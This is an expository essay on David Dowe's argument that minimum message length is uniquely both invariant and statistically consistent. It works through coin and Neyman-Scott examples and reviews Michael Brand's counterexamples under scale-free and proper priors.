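# David Dowe's case for minimum message length as a theory of inductive inference

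## How minimum message length works and what Dowe asks of an estimator

Minimum message length (MML) is a method of statistical inference. Given data and a set of hypotheses about their source, it selects the hypothesis that allows the shortest two-part message. The first part states the hypothesis, and the second states the data in a code that would be efficient if the hypothesis were true. Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced MML in 1968. Wallace was a Bayesian, meaning that he assigned probabilities to hypotheses and revised those probabilities in the light of data. Boulton favoured the most concise description, and they found that their positions were equivalent.

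David Dowe, an associate professor of information technology at Monash University, worked on the method with Wallace and has kept arguing for it since Wallace died in 2004. His fullest statement is *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness* (2010), a chapter of about eighty pages published in 2011 in the Philosophy of Statistics volume of the Handbook of the Philosophy of Science. The chapter covers topics from the construction of codes to a tipping competition on Australian football. Its boldest claim is about estimators, the rules statisticians use to turn data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Dowe wants an estimator to be both invariant and consistent. He conjectures that in general only MML and its close Bayesian relatives are both, and infers that inference done properly must be Bayesian.

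### The two-part message

Bayes's theorem gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis H, its probability once the data D are in:

Pr(H|D) = Pr(H) × Pr(D|H) / Pr(D)

Here Pr(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has seen the data, and Pr(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the largest Pr(H) × Pr(D|H). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the largest value into the smallest. The most probable hypothesis therefore minimises

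−log Pr(H) − log Pr(D|H)

Claude Shannon's information theory gives this expression a second meaning, as the length of a message. A run of n tosses of a fair coin has 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes, and specifying one of them takes n binary digits, or bits. Each outcome has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and in general an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to specify. (Real codes use whole numbers of digits, a complication that MML theorists usually ignore.) The first term is therefore the length of the hypothesis in an efficient code, and the second is the length of the data in a code that assumes the hypothesis.

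Suppose a simple hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2 and gives the data a probability of 1/1024. The message takes 1 + 10 = 11 bits. A more elaborate hypothesis has a prior of 1/16 and gives the data a probability of 1/64, so its message takes 4 + 6 = 10 bits. The elaborate hypothesis is the better choice because its message is one bit shorter, which makes it twice as probable as the simple one given the data. Nobody has to send the message. Wallace and Dowe (2000) remark in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions* that it is enough to be able to calculate the length.

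The standard non-Bayesian method, maximum likelihood, uses the second term alone and picks whatever makes the observed data most probable. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2007), in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, use curve fitting to show the danger of this. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass exactly through N data points, so a statistician who may use any polynomial and looks only at fit will end up with a curve that reproduces the noise along with the signal, which is called over-fitting. In MML, each extra coefficient lengthens the first part of the message and is worth including only if it shortens the second part by more.

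### Why an estimate needs a limited precision

The derivation above assumes that each hypothesis has a probability greater than zero, which fails for a continuous parameter. Let θ be the unknown probability that a bent coin lands heads, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). The prior probability that θ is exactly 0.9 is zero, so the code length for that value would be infinite.

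Many Bayesians avoid this problem by working with probability densities and choosing the value where the posterior density peaks, the "maximum a posteriori" estimate. But a density is probability per unit of some scale, so changing the scale can move the peak. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.9. Suppose a second statistician works with φ = θ², the chance that two further tosses both land heads. On that scale, the same beliefs have a density proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 8/9. The first statistician puts the chance of two heads at 0.81 and the second at 0.79, though they share a prior and have seen the same tosses.

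MML avoids the difficulty because a finite message can state θ only to finite precision. A rounded estimate stands for an interval of values, and an interval has a prior probability, not just a density. Wallace and Dowe say that MML maximises a posterior probability, whereas the peak-picking method maximises a posterior density. One must still choose how coarsely to round. Coarse rounding shortens the first part of the message, but the second part then relies on a value of θ that may be inaccurate.

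### Strict MML

Wallace and Boulton gave an exact answer in 1975, now called Strict MML. Sender and receiver agree on a codebook before either has seen any data. They sort all the data sets that could possibly occur into groups, and assign a single estimate θⱼ to each group j. Let r(x) be the probability of data set x averaged over the prior, and let qⱼ be the total of r(x) over the members of group j. The expected length of the message is then

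−Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ − Σⱼ Σₓ r(x) log f(x|θⱼ)

where f(x|θⱼ) is the probability of x under the group's estimate and the inner sum runs over the group's members. The first sum is the average cost of naming a group, the second the average cost of the data once the receiver knows the group. Strict MML uses the codebook that makes the total smallest.

Ten tosses can produce eleven different numbers of heads, and under the uniform prior each has probability 1/11. If all eleven share one group, the estimate is always 0.5 and the message averages 5.01 bits. If each has its own group, the average is 4.92 bits. (*Introduction to minimum message length inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) gives 9.84 bits for this case, which does not match its own formula.) The best codebook, which the paper also gives, has four groups: no heads, 1 to 4 heads, 5 to 9 heads, and 10 heads. Its estimates are 0, 0.25, 0.70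 and 1, the average proportion of heads in each group, and its messages average 3.65 bits.

A fast algorithm can find such a codebook for one-dimensional problems like the coin. In general, though, the number of possible groupings grows very quickly, and the search is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Dowe recalls that Wallace called Strict MML "gritty".

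### The Wallace-Freeman approximation

In practice most users of MML turn to a formula that Wallace and Peter Freeman published in 1987. For d parameters, with natural logarithms, the message length is approximately

−log h(θ) + ½ log F(θ) + (d/2) log κ + d/2 − log f(x|θ)

With a single parameter θ, if the sender rounds θ to an interval of width w, the interval's prior probability is about h(θ) × w, where h is the prior density. Stating the interval therefore adds about −log(h(θ) × w) to the message length. Rounding also lengthens the second part of the message by F(θ) × w²/24 on average, where F(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data can be expected to pin down the parameter. The sum of these two terms is smallest when w² = 12/F(θ).

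Substituting that width gives the formula. The term −log h(θ) is longer for estimates that the prior makes less probable. The next two terms, ½ log F(θ) and (d/2) log κ, account for the precision with which the estimate is stated, where κ is a constant that depends only on the number of parameters (1/12 for one parameter). The term d/2 allows for the extra length caused by rounding the estimate, and −log f(x|θ) is the length of the data encoded using the estimate. Without the Fisher term, minimising the expression would only locate the peak of the posterior density.

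For a coin that lands heads y times in n tosses, F(θ) = n/(θ(1 − θ)), and with a uniform prior the message is shortest at θ = (y + ½)/(n + 1). Nine heads in ten tosses give an estimate of 9.5/11 = 0.864. The interval is about 0.38 wide, so the first part of the message takes 1.4 bits and the second takes 2.2. An interval of that width centred on 0.864 extends past 1, a sign that ten tosses are rather few for the formula. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator*, derive the formula from Strict MML by assuming that the codebook has very many groups, each of small probability, whereas the best codebook for ten tosses has four groups.

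MML is easily confused with the minimum description length principle, a later, related method with a similar name that Jorma Rissanen first published in 1978. Rissanen also looked for short encodings, but he wanted to do without Bayesian priors. His method is meant to select the best class of models (straight lines rather than parabolas, say), whereas MML selects one fully specified hypothesis. Its best-known later form, normalised maximum likelihood, does not use a two-part message.

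### Between over-fitting and under-fitting

Dowe places MML between maximum likelihood and a Bayesian method that errs in the opposite direction. That method rests on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(f, g) = Σ f log(f/g)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from f to g is the average extra length that results from encoding data from f with a code designed for g. It depends on the order of f and g. Encoding a fair coin as if it landed heads 90 per cent of the time adds 0.74 bits a toss, while encoding a coin with that bias as if it were fair adds 0.53. Since the true f is unknown, a Bayesian can average the divergence over the posterior and choose the g with the smallest average. Dowe calls the result minEKL, for minimum expected Kullback-Leibler distance. For the coin with the uniform prior, the minEKL estimate is (y + 1)/(n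 + 2).

| Estimate of θ | Formula | 5 heads in 10 | 9 heads in 10 | 10 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | y/n | 0.500 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Wallace-Freeman | (y + ½)/(n + 1) | 0.500 | 0.864 | 0.955 |
| minEKL | (y + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.917 |
| Strict MML | average of the group | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.000 |

Maximum likelihood estimates the probability of heads as the observed proportion, so after ten heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of zero. The minEKL estimate is the most cautious of the three, because the divergence becomes infinite if g gives zero probability to something that can happen. The Wallace-Freeman estimate falls between them. As a rule of thumb, Dowe says that the MML estimate lies between maximum likelihood, which over-fits, and minEKL, which under-fits.

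In another of his examples, a visitor to a town where the buses are numbered 1 to θ sees a single bus and has to guess how many there are. Maximum likelihood gives the number on that bus, the lowest possible answer. MinEKL has to give the highest number that the prior allows, to avoid an infinite penalty. The MML estimate is almost bound to fall between them, as Dowe more or less concedes, so the example is better at illustrating the two extremes than at supporting MML.

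The rule of thumb fails for strict MML even in the coin example. Strict MML gives an estimate of 0.70 for nine heads, well below the range of 0.833 to 0.900, and gives the same estimate for five heads. The mirror image of its codebook, with groups of 1 to 5 and 6 to 9 heads, is exactly as short but gives 0.75 for nine heads. These discrepancies shrink as the numbers of tosses and groups grow. Makalic and Schmidt also find that the approximate and exact expected message lengths differ by less than 0.1 bits from five tosses upward. But two codes of almost equal length can still produce quite different estimates from a small sample, so for small samples the rule of thumb is better read as a claim about the Wallace-Freeman formula.

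### Invariance and consistency

An estimator is invariant if its answer does not depend on how the statistician parameterises the problem. Dowe's example is a circle. Someone who estimates the radius and calculates the area from it should get the same area as someone who estimates the area directly. Dowe allows that the appeal of invariance is partly aesthetic, but thinks invariance matters more when nothing in the problem favours one parameterisation over another.

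Maximum likelihood is invariant because relabelling a parameter doesn't change the probability of the data. Strict MML is also invariant, as is minEKL, which compares whole distributions regardless of how they are labelled. The peak of the posterior density is not invariant, as the two statisticians with the bent coin discovered. The Wallace-Freeman formula also contains a prior density, but it remains invariant because a smooth change of scale multiplies that density and the square root of the Fisher information by the same factor, which cancels.

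Consistency concerns what happens as data accumulate. If θ̂ is the estimate from N observations, Dowe's definition runs: for every true value θ and every ε > 0, there is some N₀ such that for all N ≥ N₀

Pr(|θ − θ̂| < ε) > 1 − ε

So for any margin of error, however narrow, enough data will make it almost certain that the estimate falls within it. Dowe adds a version that replaces |θ − θ̂| with KL(θ, θ̂), so that the definition does not depend on the parameterisation. He thinks an inconsistent method defeats the purpose of collecting more data.

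The second requirement, consistency, does little to distinguish between estimators in ordinary problems. Makalic and Schmidt prove that the Wallace-Freeman estimator is consistent for independent observations in regular models, roughly those with a fixed set of parameters and a smooth likelihood. Their proof shows that it differs from maximum likelihood only by a penalty with weight 1/n, which shrinks as the sample size n grows. Maximum likelihood is also consistent under these conditions, and it is invariant. Invariance and consistency can therefore favour MML over maximum likelihood only in less ordinary problems. Dowe and colleagues use problems where the number of unknown parameters grows with the data, so that the amount of data per parameter stays bounded.

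## Measuring many people's heights twice: the problem behind Dowe's conjecture

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published the best-known problem of this kind in 1948. In Dowe's version, someone measures the heights of N people, J times each, with an instrument whose errors follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve) for everyone. The unknowns are the N true heights and the standard deviation σ of the errors, so there are JN measurements for N + 1 unknowns. Each additional person adds J measurements and one unknown, so the number of measurements per unknown is always less than J.

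No method can determine the individual heights precisely. Each person is measured only twice, and measuring more people doesn't make the average of those two readings any less uncertain. So when Dowe calls an estimator consistent for this problem, he can only be referring to its estimate of σ, since every reading provides information about σ.

### Too little noise and too much

Suppose that each person is measured twice (J = 2) and the true error variance σ² is 4. Maximum likelihood estimates each person's height as the mean of their two readings, and σ² as s², the average squared deviation of the readings from each person's own mean. The mean of two readings lies midway between them, so it is usually closer to them than the true height is. If the readings differ by d, each lies d/2 from the mean. The variance of d is 4 + 4 = 8, so (d/2)² averages 8/4 = 2. As the number of people N grows,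 s² approaches 2, half the true value.

The standard textbook correction for the same bias in a single sample is to divide by J − 1 instead of J. With one person and many readings, the correction hardly matters, because the bias shrinks as J grows. In the Neyman-Scott problem, J stays fixed, so adding more people does not reduce the bias.

The minEKL estimate of σ² is instead too high. It is chosen to best predict further readings, and a further reading can differ from the estimated height both because the instrument errs and because the estimated height is itself wrong. The instrument's error contributes a variance of 4, and the error in the estimated height contributes 4/2 = 2, the variance of an average of two readings. Under the Wallace prior, which is uniform in each height and proportional to 1/σ, the minEKL estimate therefore tends to 6.

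| Readings per person | Maximum likelihood | Wallace-Freeman | minEKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The table gives the values that the estimates of σ² approach as the number of people grows, when the true value is 4. It illustrates Dowe's rule of thumb that MML falls between the other two.

Dowe and colleagues used the case of two readings in an argument with the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober. Forster and Sober favoured Akaike's information criterion, a non-Bayesian method that penalises maximum likelihood for each parameter in a model, and Forster defended it as a means to accurate prediction. Here every candidate has the same N + 1 parameters, so the penalty changes nothing and the criterion gives 2, as maximum likelihood does. This is neither the true value nor 6, the value that predicts best. Dowe and colleagues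 accept 6 for someone who wants to be surprised as little as possible by the next reading, but not for someone who wants to know how accurate the instrument is. The example shows that prediction and inference can require different values, and that Akaike's criterion can fail to give either.

### How the Fisher information corrects the error

Dowe and Wallace (1997), in *Resolving the Neyman-Scott problem by Minimum Message Length*, presented MML as a solution. The Wallace-Freeman formula gives the result in a few lines. Under the Wallace prior the best estimate of each height is still the average of that person's readings, which leaves only σ to find. Dropping everything that does not depend on σ, the message length has three components:

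- The data, encoded with the estimates, contribute NJ log σ + NJs²/(2σ²).
- The prior contributes log σ, because it is proportional to 1/σ.
- The Fisher information is J/σ² for each height and 2NJ/σ² for σ itself. Multiplied together, these give a constant divided by σ^(2N+2), and half the logarithm of that is −(N + 1) log σ.

The total is

N(J − 1) log σ + NJs²/(2σ²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives N(J − 1)/σ = NJs²/σ³, so the message is shortest at

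σ² = Js²/(J − 1)

With two readings per person this is 2s², which tends to 4.

The correction comes from the number of bits needed to state the heights. If the instrument is inaccurate, there is no point in stating a height precisely, so a larger σ means coarser rounding and a shorter first part. If s² = 2, the two candidate values of σ² are 2 and 4. Moving from 2 to 4 makes the rounding intervals √2 times as wide, which shortens the first part by half a bit per person. The readings then take about 0.28 bits more per person, because 4 fits them less well than 2. The net saving is 0.22 bits per person, or about 220 bits for a thousand people. Maximum likelihood misses this saving because it counts only the bits used for the readings.

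The prior on σ has almost no effect. It adds a single log σ, compared with N of them from the heights, and a uniform prior on σ would lead to the same limit. Using the Wallace prior without the Fisher information does not solve the problem, because the peak of the joint posterior density is at σ² = NJs²/(NJ + 1), which tends to 2, just as the maximum likelihood estimate does. Being Bayesian is therefore not enough. The prior on the heights matters more. The Wallace prior gives them the same density whatever the value of σ. A prior that made their density depend on σ could add a term for every person and cancel the correction, as the scale-free prior does in Michael Brand's counterexample.

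Dowe's chapter extends the calculation to a panel-data model from the econometrician Tony Lancaster, in which each of N individuals has its own unknown baseline but all share one regression slope and one error variance. The Wallace-Freeman formula again correctly adjusts for the estimated baselines, apart from a term that becomes negligible as N grows.

### Removing the heights first

Classical statisticians had their own remedy, which was to eliminate the heights before estimating σ. One way is to condition on each person's average, which with two readings amounts to keeping only the difference between them. The true height cancels out of the difference, which has variance 2σ². This leaves an ordinary problem with N observations and one unknown. The maximum likelihood estimate of σ² is then half the average squared difference, or 2s², which tends to the correct value of 4.

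The other way is to integrate the likelihood over all values of each height. Each integration multiplies the likelihood by a constant times σ, so N of them turn σ^(−NJ) into σ^(−N(J−1)). The negative logarithm of the result is N(J − 1) log σ + NJs²/(2σ²), the same expression that the Wallace-Freeman formula produced, so it has the same minimum.

Dowe and Wallace acknowledged this. In their abstract, they call the marginalised maximum likelihood estimate, obtained by integration, "one way around this problem", and say they would ideally like to find a related problem in which maximum likelihood fails and marginalisation is impossible. This is a considerable concession, because such a problem would make a much better argument for MML than the current one does.

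In 1998 Dowe and three co-authors objected that the remedy gives a different answer from the one the same method gives when it estimates everything together. Maximum likelihood estimates σ² as 2 when it estimates the heights and σ jointly, but as 4 when the heights are first eliminated and it estimates σ alone. The instrument and the readings are the same, so it is awkward that the estimate of the instrument's accuracy should depend on whether anyone also wants to know the heights.

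The objection has some force against maximum likelihood as a universal method. A statistician has to notice that the heights are causing trouble and then find a way to remove them, which may not be possible in a harder problem. The Wallace-Freeman formula can be applied without these steps. It also passes the test that Dowe and his co-authors set, at least here, because it gives Js²/(J − 1) again when applied to σ alone, after integrating out the heights under the Wallace prior.

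But the objection doesn't show that the remedy is wrong, or that only a Bayesian can avoid the disagreement. With the Wallace prior, the peak of the posterior density has the same defect, since its estimate of σ² tends to 2 when one estimates everything together and to 4 when one integrates out the heights first. A classical statistician can also report a single value of σ², by using each person's average to estimate that person's height and Js²/(J − 1) to estimate σ². These are exactly the Wallace-Freeman estimates. Using two procedures where MML uses one is less elegant, but the estimates are no worse.

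A defender of MML might reply that the remedy is Bayesian in disguise. Dowe (2008), in *Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference*, says that classical methods often turn to Bayesianism for help with such problems. That is a fair description of integration, which has to weight the possible heights somehow, and equal weights for heights are not equal weights for their logarithms. But conditioning needs no prior, because the distribution of the difference between a person's two readings depends only on σ. The resulting estimate is also invariant, since estimating σ² and taking the square root gives the same answer as estimating σ directly. So on the Neyman-Scott problem, at least, a non-Bayesian method is both consistent and invariant.

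### From one problem to a conjecture

Dowe's first conjecture is that only MML and "very closely-related Bayesian methods" are in general both consistent and invariant. The second, which he calls a back-up, is that if any non-Bayesian method is both, it will be "far less efficient than MML", meaning that it will need far more data to get equally close to the truth. The remaining conjectures concern cases where the true model is not among those being considered. An estimator can then at best approach the nearest available model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Dowe expects MML to do so, and expects any non-Bayesian method that also does so to be less efficient.

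Dowe traces the first conjecture to the 1998 paper that raised the objection to marginalisation, and a panel at a statistics conference discussed the conjecture that same year. By 2000 Wallace and Dowe had described MML in an abstract as consistent and efficient, without limiting the claim to particular types of problem. Dowe had added the back-up conjecture by January 2007, when both appeared in nearly their final wording in the slides for his *MML and statistically consistent invariant (objective?) Bayesian probabilistic inference* (2007).

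The scope of the conjecture has varied. Dowe's 2008 article contains the general wording, but an earlier passage in it claims only that, on harder problems where the data per parameter are bounded, no non-Bayesian method can be both invariant and consistent. The abstract for his talk *MML, statistically consistent invariant Bayesian probabilistic inference and the elusive model paradox* limits the uniqueness of MML to the same problems and says that MML's success with them led to the conjecture. The narrower version is more sensible to defend. Since maximum likelihood has both properties in ordinary problems, "in general" has to mean something like "across the whole range of problems, including the hard ones".

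Read that way, the conjecture survives the classical remedy, because conditioning works only for particular problems. The back-up conjecture is harder to defend. In the problem that inspired it, the conditional estimate of σ² equals the Wallace-Freeman estimate for every data set, so it cannot be less efficient. Dowe would have to say that a method counts as a rival only if it applies to every problem, and he does not spell that out. He also leaves open how close a "very closely-related" Bayesian method must be. For example, the posterior median of σ, after the heights have been integrated out, is consistent here and gives matching answers for σ and σ², but it does not involve a message.

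Dowe and Wallace had derived something narrower than any of the conjectures. They had shown that the Wallace-Freeman estimate of σ is consistent for the Neyman-Scott problem, and the chapter reports the same for a related approximation, the Ideal Group estimator. Maximum likelihood, the posterior peak and minEKL all fail on this problem. Those results hold under the priors used to obtain them.

Dowe also cites other problems with bounded data per parameter. In latent factor analysis, N people might sit J aptitude tests, and the statistician has to estimate a score for each person and a weight for each test. In mixture modelling, the data come from several overlapping groups, and the statistician has to estimate which group each item belongs to. For factor analysis, Dowe points to empirical studies in which MML outperformed maximum likelihood and Akaike's criterion, even when those methods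 were combined with Bayesian priors. Such studies are good evidence that MML works well at the sample sizes tested, but they can't establish what happens as the amount of data grows without bound.

The word "only" is a further extrapolation. Supporting it would require ruling out every other method, including those nobody has invented yet, and Dowe offers no argument that does this. His evidence is that the familiar rivals fail and that he is "yet to see anything I could legitimately call a counter-example".

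Dowe sketches an argument that a method that is consistent within a set of models can also approach a true model outside that set. Suppose the available models can approximate the truth as closely as one likes, as mixtures of normal distributions can approximate many other distributions. A consistent method can get arbitrarily close to a model that is itself arbitrarily close to the truth, and so, it would seem, to the truth. But consistency allows the amount of data required to differ from one model to another. That amount may grow without limit as the approximating models get closer to the truth, in which case no amount of data from the true source is guaranteed to be enough. Peter Grünwald and John Langford had shown that various Bayesian and minimum description length methods can be inconsistent when the true model is missing. Dowe mentions their result and says he knows of no evidence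 that it affects MML.

The remaining claim is that MML is consistent in general. Dowe and Wallace based it on theorems by Wallace and Freeman and by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover. Barron and Cover's theorem concerns repeated independent draws from a single distribution, whereas in the Neyman-Scott problem each new person has their own distribution. Dowe and colleagues also argue informally that the first part of a Strict MML message must contain all of the pattern in the data and nothing else, because otherwise the message would not be the shortest possible. If the first part left out some of the pattern, the second part would still contain it and could be compressed further. If the first part included noise, it would contain something redundant.

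This argument fits the Neyman-Scott problem poorly. The first part has to state every height, and the best available figure for each is an average of J readings, which contains some of their noise. A clean separation of pattern from noise is therefore impossible, and the argument gives no reason to expect a correct estimate of σ without one. No one had checked by calculating the Strict MML codebook for the problem, either. Brand observes in *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (2016) that people had widely cited Strict MML as consistent in general, but only on the basis of informal arguments.

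## Michael Brand's counterexamples and what they leave standing

In 2007 Dowe, Gardner and Oppy described MML as "not known ever to be statistically inconsistent". Michael Brand, a colleague of Dowe's at Monash, later found a counterexample in the Neyman-Scott problem itself (Brand 2016). He revised the paper several times, most recently in January 2020, and thanked Dowe in it for his help.

### A prior that cancels the correction

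Brand keeps the people, the readings and the instrument, and changes only the prior. The Wallace prior is proportional to 1/σ however many people there are. Brand's scale-free prior is proportional to 1/σ^(N+1), so it has an extra factor of 1/σ for each person. It therefore adds (N + 1) log σ to the Wallace-Freeman message length, while the Fisher information contributes −(N + 1) log σ, as before. The two cancel, leaving

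NJ log σ + NJs²/(2σ²)

This is only the length of the readings, so the message is shortest at σ² = s², the maximum likelihood estimate. With two readings per person and a true variance of 4, that estimate tends to 2. Moving from 2 to 4 saves half a bit per person because the heights are stated more coarsely, but the scale-free prior adds the same half-bit back.

The scale-free prior is the Jeffreys prior, which is by definition proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Combining the Wallace-Freeman formula with this prior therefore cancels the two terms in any problem and leaves maximum likelihood. This does harm wherever maximum likelihood is inconsistent, though not in the many-sided version of the coin problem, for which Dowe had already pointed out the cancellation in his chapter.

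Strict MML needs a separate proof, since nobody can find its codebook by searching. The scale-free problem has a symmetry that helps. Adding a constant to one person's readings, or multiplying everyone's readings by a constant, produces an exact copy of the same problem. The average probability r(x) of a data set, taken over the prior, is proportional to s^(−NJ). Encoding the data with estimated heights μₙ and error σ therefore takes more than −log r(x) by a constant plus

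NJ log(σ/s) + (NJs² + J Σ(mₙ − μₙ)²)/(2σ²)

where mₙ is the average of person n's readings. For any data set this excess is smallest when μₙ = mₙ and σ = s, and the minimum is the same for all data sets. Large values of σ no longer have the advantage that corrected the bias under the Wallace prior. That leaves the complication that Strict MML must assign one estimate to a whole group of data sets. Brand handles this without approximation and concludes that Strict MML is inconsistent too. He describes his solution as the first explicit one for a natural problem with many dimensions.

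Brand also repaired Wallace's proof for the Ideal Group estimator, which gives each possible estimate the group of data sets that suits it best and ignores the requirement that groups must not overlap. His results for the three methods are:

| Method | Wallace prior | Scale-free prior |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace-Freeman | consistent | inconsistent |
| Ideal Group | consistent | inconsistent |
| Strict MML | unknown | inconsistent |

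The "unknown" matters a lot for Dowe's case because the Neyman-Scott problem is his main evidence that MML is consistent where other methods fail. Nobody has shown that Strict MML, the exact form of MML, is consistent on that problem under any prior. The success of the Wallace-Freeman approximation doesn't settle the question because, as *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (2024) points out, the approximation comes with no guarantee about how far it departs from Strict MML.

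### Is the prior to blame?

Dowe does not seem to have published a reply, but his chapter, which predates the counterexample, contains arguments he could use in one. He complains about critics who sabotage Bayesian methods with a "pathological" prior, and compares this to withholding most of the relevant variables from a method and then blaming the method for the result. He wants a prior to lie between what one really suspects and something innocuous. He also objects to the Jeffreys prior because it depends on the strength and location of the measuring instruments, which should have little to do with prior beliefs, and because it does not always have a finite total.

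Brand calls the scale-free prior "in no way pathological". It comes from a standard rule, and the weight it gives to a range of heights and errors stays the same when they are all multiplied by a constant. But it favours a small σ more strongly with every person added to the study. For a thousand people, its density at σ² = 2 is about 2⁵⁰⁰ times its density at σ² = 4. Planning to measure more people hardly seems a reason to be so much more confident in the instrument.

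The posterior distribution shows how much of the failure comes from the prior. Multiply the likelihood by the scale-free prior and integrate over the heights. Each integration contributes a factor of σ, so the posterior density of σ is proportional to

σ^(−NJ−1) exp(−NJs²/(2σ²))

In terms of 1/σ², the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape NJ/2 and rate NJs²/2. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate, which is 1/s², and its standard deviation is the mean divided by the square root of the shape. If a thousand people are each measured twice and s² = 2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.016. The true value of 1/σ² is 0.25, nearly sixteen standard deviations below the mean. As more people are measured, the posterior concentrates more tightly around the wrong value.

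A Bayesian who reported the posterior mean or median would make the same error, so the fault is not peculiar to MML. This helps Dowe against the charge that MML adds an error of its own, but it doesn't justify a general claim of consistency that doesn't mention the prior.

Bayesians outside the MML school had their own reasons to avoid the Jeffreys prior in problems with many parameters. James Berger and José Bernardo developed "reference priors", which treat the quantity of interest separately from the other parameters, and the Wallace prior is a reference prior for this problem. Dowe could therefore reject the scale-free prior on grounds independent of his conjecture. He would then have to add "given a suitable prior" to the conjecture and explain which priors are suitable, without defining them as the ones that give the right answer.

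### Proper priors

Both the Wallace prior and the scale-free prior are improper, meaning that their total weight is infinite. To see whether this causes the trouble, suppose that σ lies between two fixed limits, with a density proportional to 1/σ. Given σ, let the heights follow a normal distribution around a known centre, with standard deviation Lσ. This is a genuine probability distribution, and for large L it closely resembles the scale-free prior over any moderate range of heights. Repeating the Wallace-Freeman calculation gives

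σ² = s² + A/(JL² + 1)

where A is the average squared distance of people's mean readings from the centre. (The posterior mean of 1/σ² leads to practically the same value.)

With two readings per person, a true σ of 2 cm and L = 100, the prior implies that people's heights have a standard deviation of two metres. If that is the true figure, A is about 40,002, the second term is 2, and the estimate is 4, which is correct. If the heights' true standard deviation is 10 cm, A is about 102 and the second term is only 0.005, so the estimate stays close to 2. As L grows, the prior approaches the scale-free prior, and the second term vanishes for any given data.

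With this family of proper priors, the method fails only if the heights are very different from what one would expect under the prior. It still fails by Dowe's definition, which requires an estimator to approach the truth for every true value. A Bayesian who cares about performance averaged over the prior has much less to worry about.

A second result concerns Strict MML and uses proper priors from the start. In *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems*, Brand and Hendrey (2019) consider problems where the possible parameter values and observations can be listed, and the observations need not be independent. No estimator is consistent on every such problem, since in some of them even unlimited data would not identify the truth. But choosing the most probable hypothesis is consistent wherever any method is. Maximum likelihood is consistent on a smaller class of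 problems, those with "distinctive likelihoods", where parameter values must get closer together as the distributions they produce become more similar, but Strict MML can fail even within that class.

This counts more strongly against the conjecture than the Neyman-Scott result does, because it can't be attributed to an unusual improper prior. Brand and Hendrey say it refutes Dowe's claim that MML is consistent on wider classes of problems than maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood, which is non-Bayesian and invariant, is reliable here on a class of problems where the exact form of MML is not.

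However, the method that does best is very close to MML. When hypotheses have probabilities and not just densities, the most probable one also has the shortest basic two-part message. Relabelling the hypotheses does not change their probabilities, so the choice is also invariant. The failure comes from Strict MML's further step of grouping the data sets to shorten the average message. A defender of MML could fall back on the simpler version for discrete problems, but would then have to give up the claim that Strict MML is the ideal that the other versions approximate.

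### An estimator without a message

In *RKL*, Brand (2017) presents his second counterexample, an estimator of his own that reverses the divergence minEKL uses. Whereas minEKL minimises the posterior average of KL(f, g), with f the unknown true distribution, RKL minimises the posterior average of KL(g, f). Like minEKL, it is invariant.

The reversal matters in the Neyman-Scott problem because the divergence measures errors in the heights relative to a variance. In minEKL that variance is the estimate itself, so one can make the errors in the heights look smaller by inflating the estimate of σ. In RKL it is the true variance, and inflating the estimate gains nothing. The part of the average divergence that depends on the estimate σ̂² is

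(NJ/2) × (σ̂² E(1/σ²|x) − log σ̂²)

where E(1/σ²|x) is the posterior mean of 1/σ². Setting the derivative to zero gives σ̂² = 1/E(1/σ²|x).

Under the Wallace prior, 1/σ² has a gamma posterior with shape N(J − 1)/2 and rate NJs²/2. The posterior mean is (J − 1)/(Js²), so RKL estimates σ² as Js²/(J − 1), which is the Wallace-Freeman estimate. RKL also gives the same answer whether one estimates the heights along with σ or leaves them out, as Dowe and his co-authors demanded in 1998.

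Brand also claims a more general theorem, that RKL is consistent for the Neyman-Scott problem under every valid prior, proper or improper, that gives no parameter value zero density. He calls a prior valid if averaging the likelihood over it gives a finite result. The scale-free prior, which Brand had used against MML, meets both conditions, since the average is proportional to s^(−NJ). But the posterior mean of 1/σ² under that prior is 1/s², so RKL returns the inconsistent estimate s², and the theorem is false as stated.

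The error comes early in the proof. Brand notes that the problem has a consistent estimator, namely Js²/(J − 1), and infers that the posterior must concentrate around the true σ. The rest of the proof only ensures that values of σ near zero, where 1/σ² is enormous, do not upset the average. For discrete problems with proper priors the inference is sound, and Brand and Hendrey prove it. It is not sound for an improper prior whose power of σ grows with the number of people. The estimator Js²/(J − 1) ignores the prior, so its success reveals nothing about what the prior does to the posterior. For a prior proportional to 1/σ^F, the RKL estimate is

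NJs²/(N(J − 1) + F − 1)

and it tends to the true variance only if F becomes negligible compared with N.

The following table gives the limits for two readings per person and a true variance of 4. Conditional maximum likelihood, the classical remedy, uses only the difference between each person's two readings.

| Estimate of σ² | Wallace prior | Scale-free prior |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (uses no prior) | 2 | 2 |
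| Conditional maximum likelihood (uses no prior) | 4 | 4 |
| Wallace-Freeman | 4 | 2 |
| RKL | 4 | 2 |
| minEKL | 6 | 3 |

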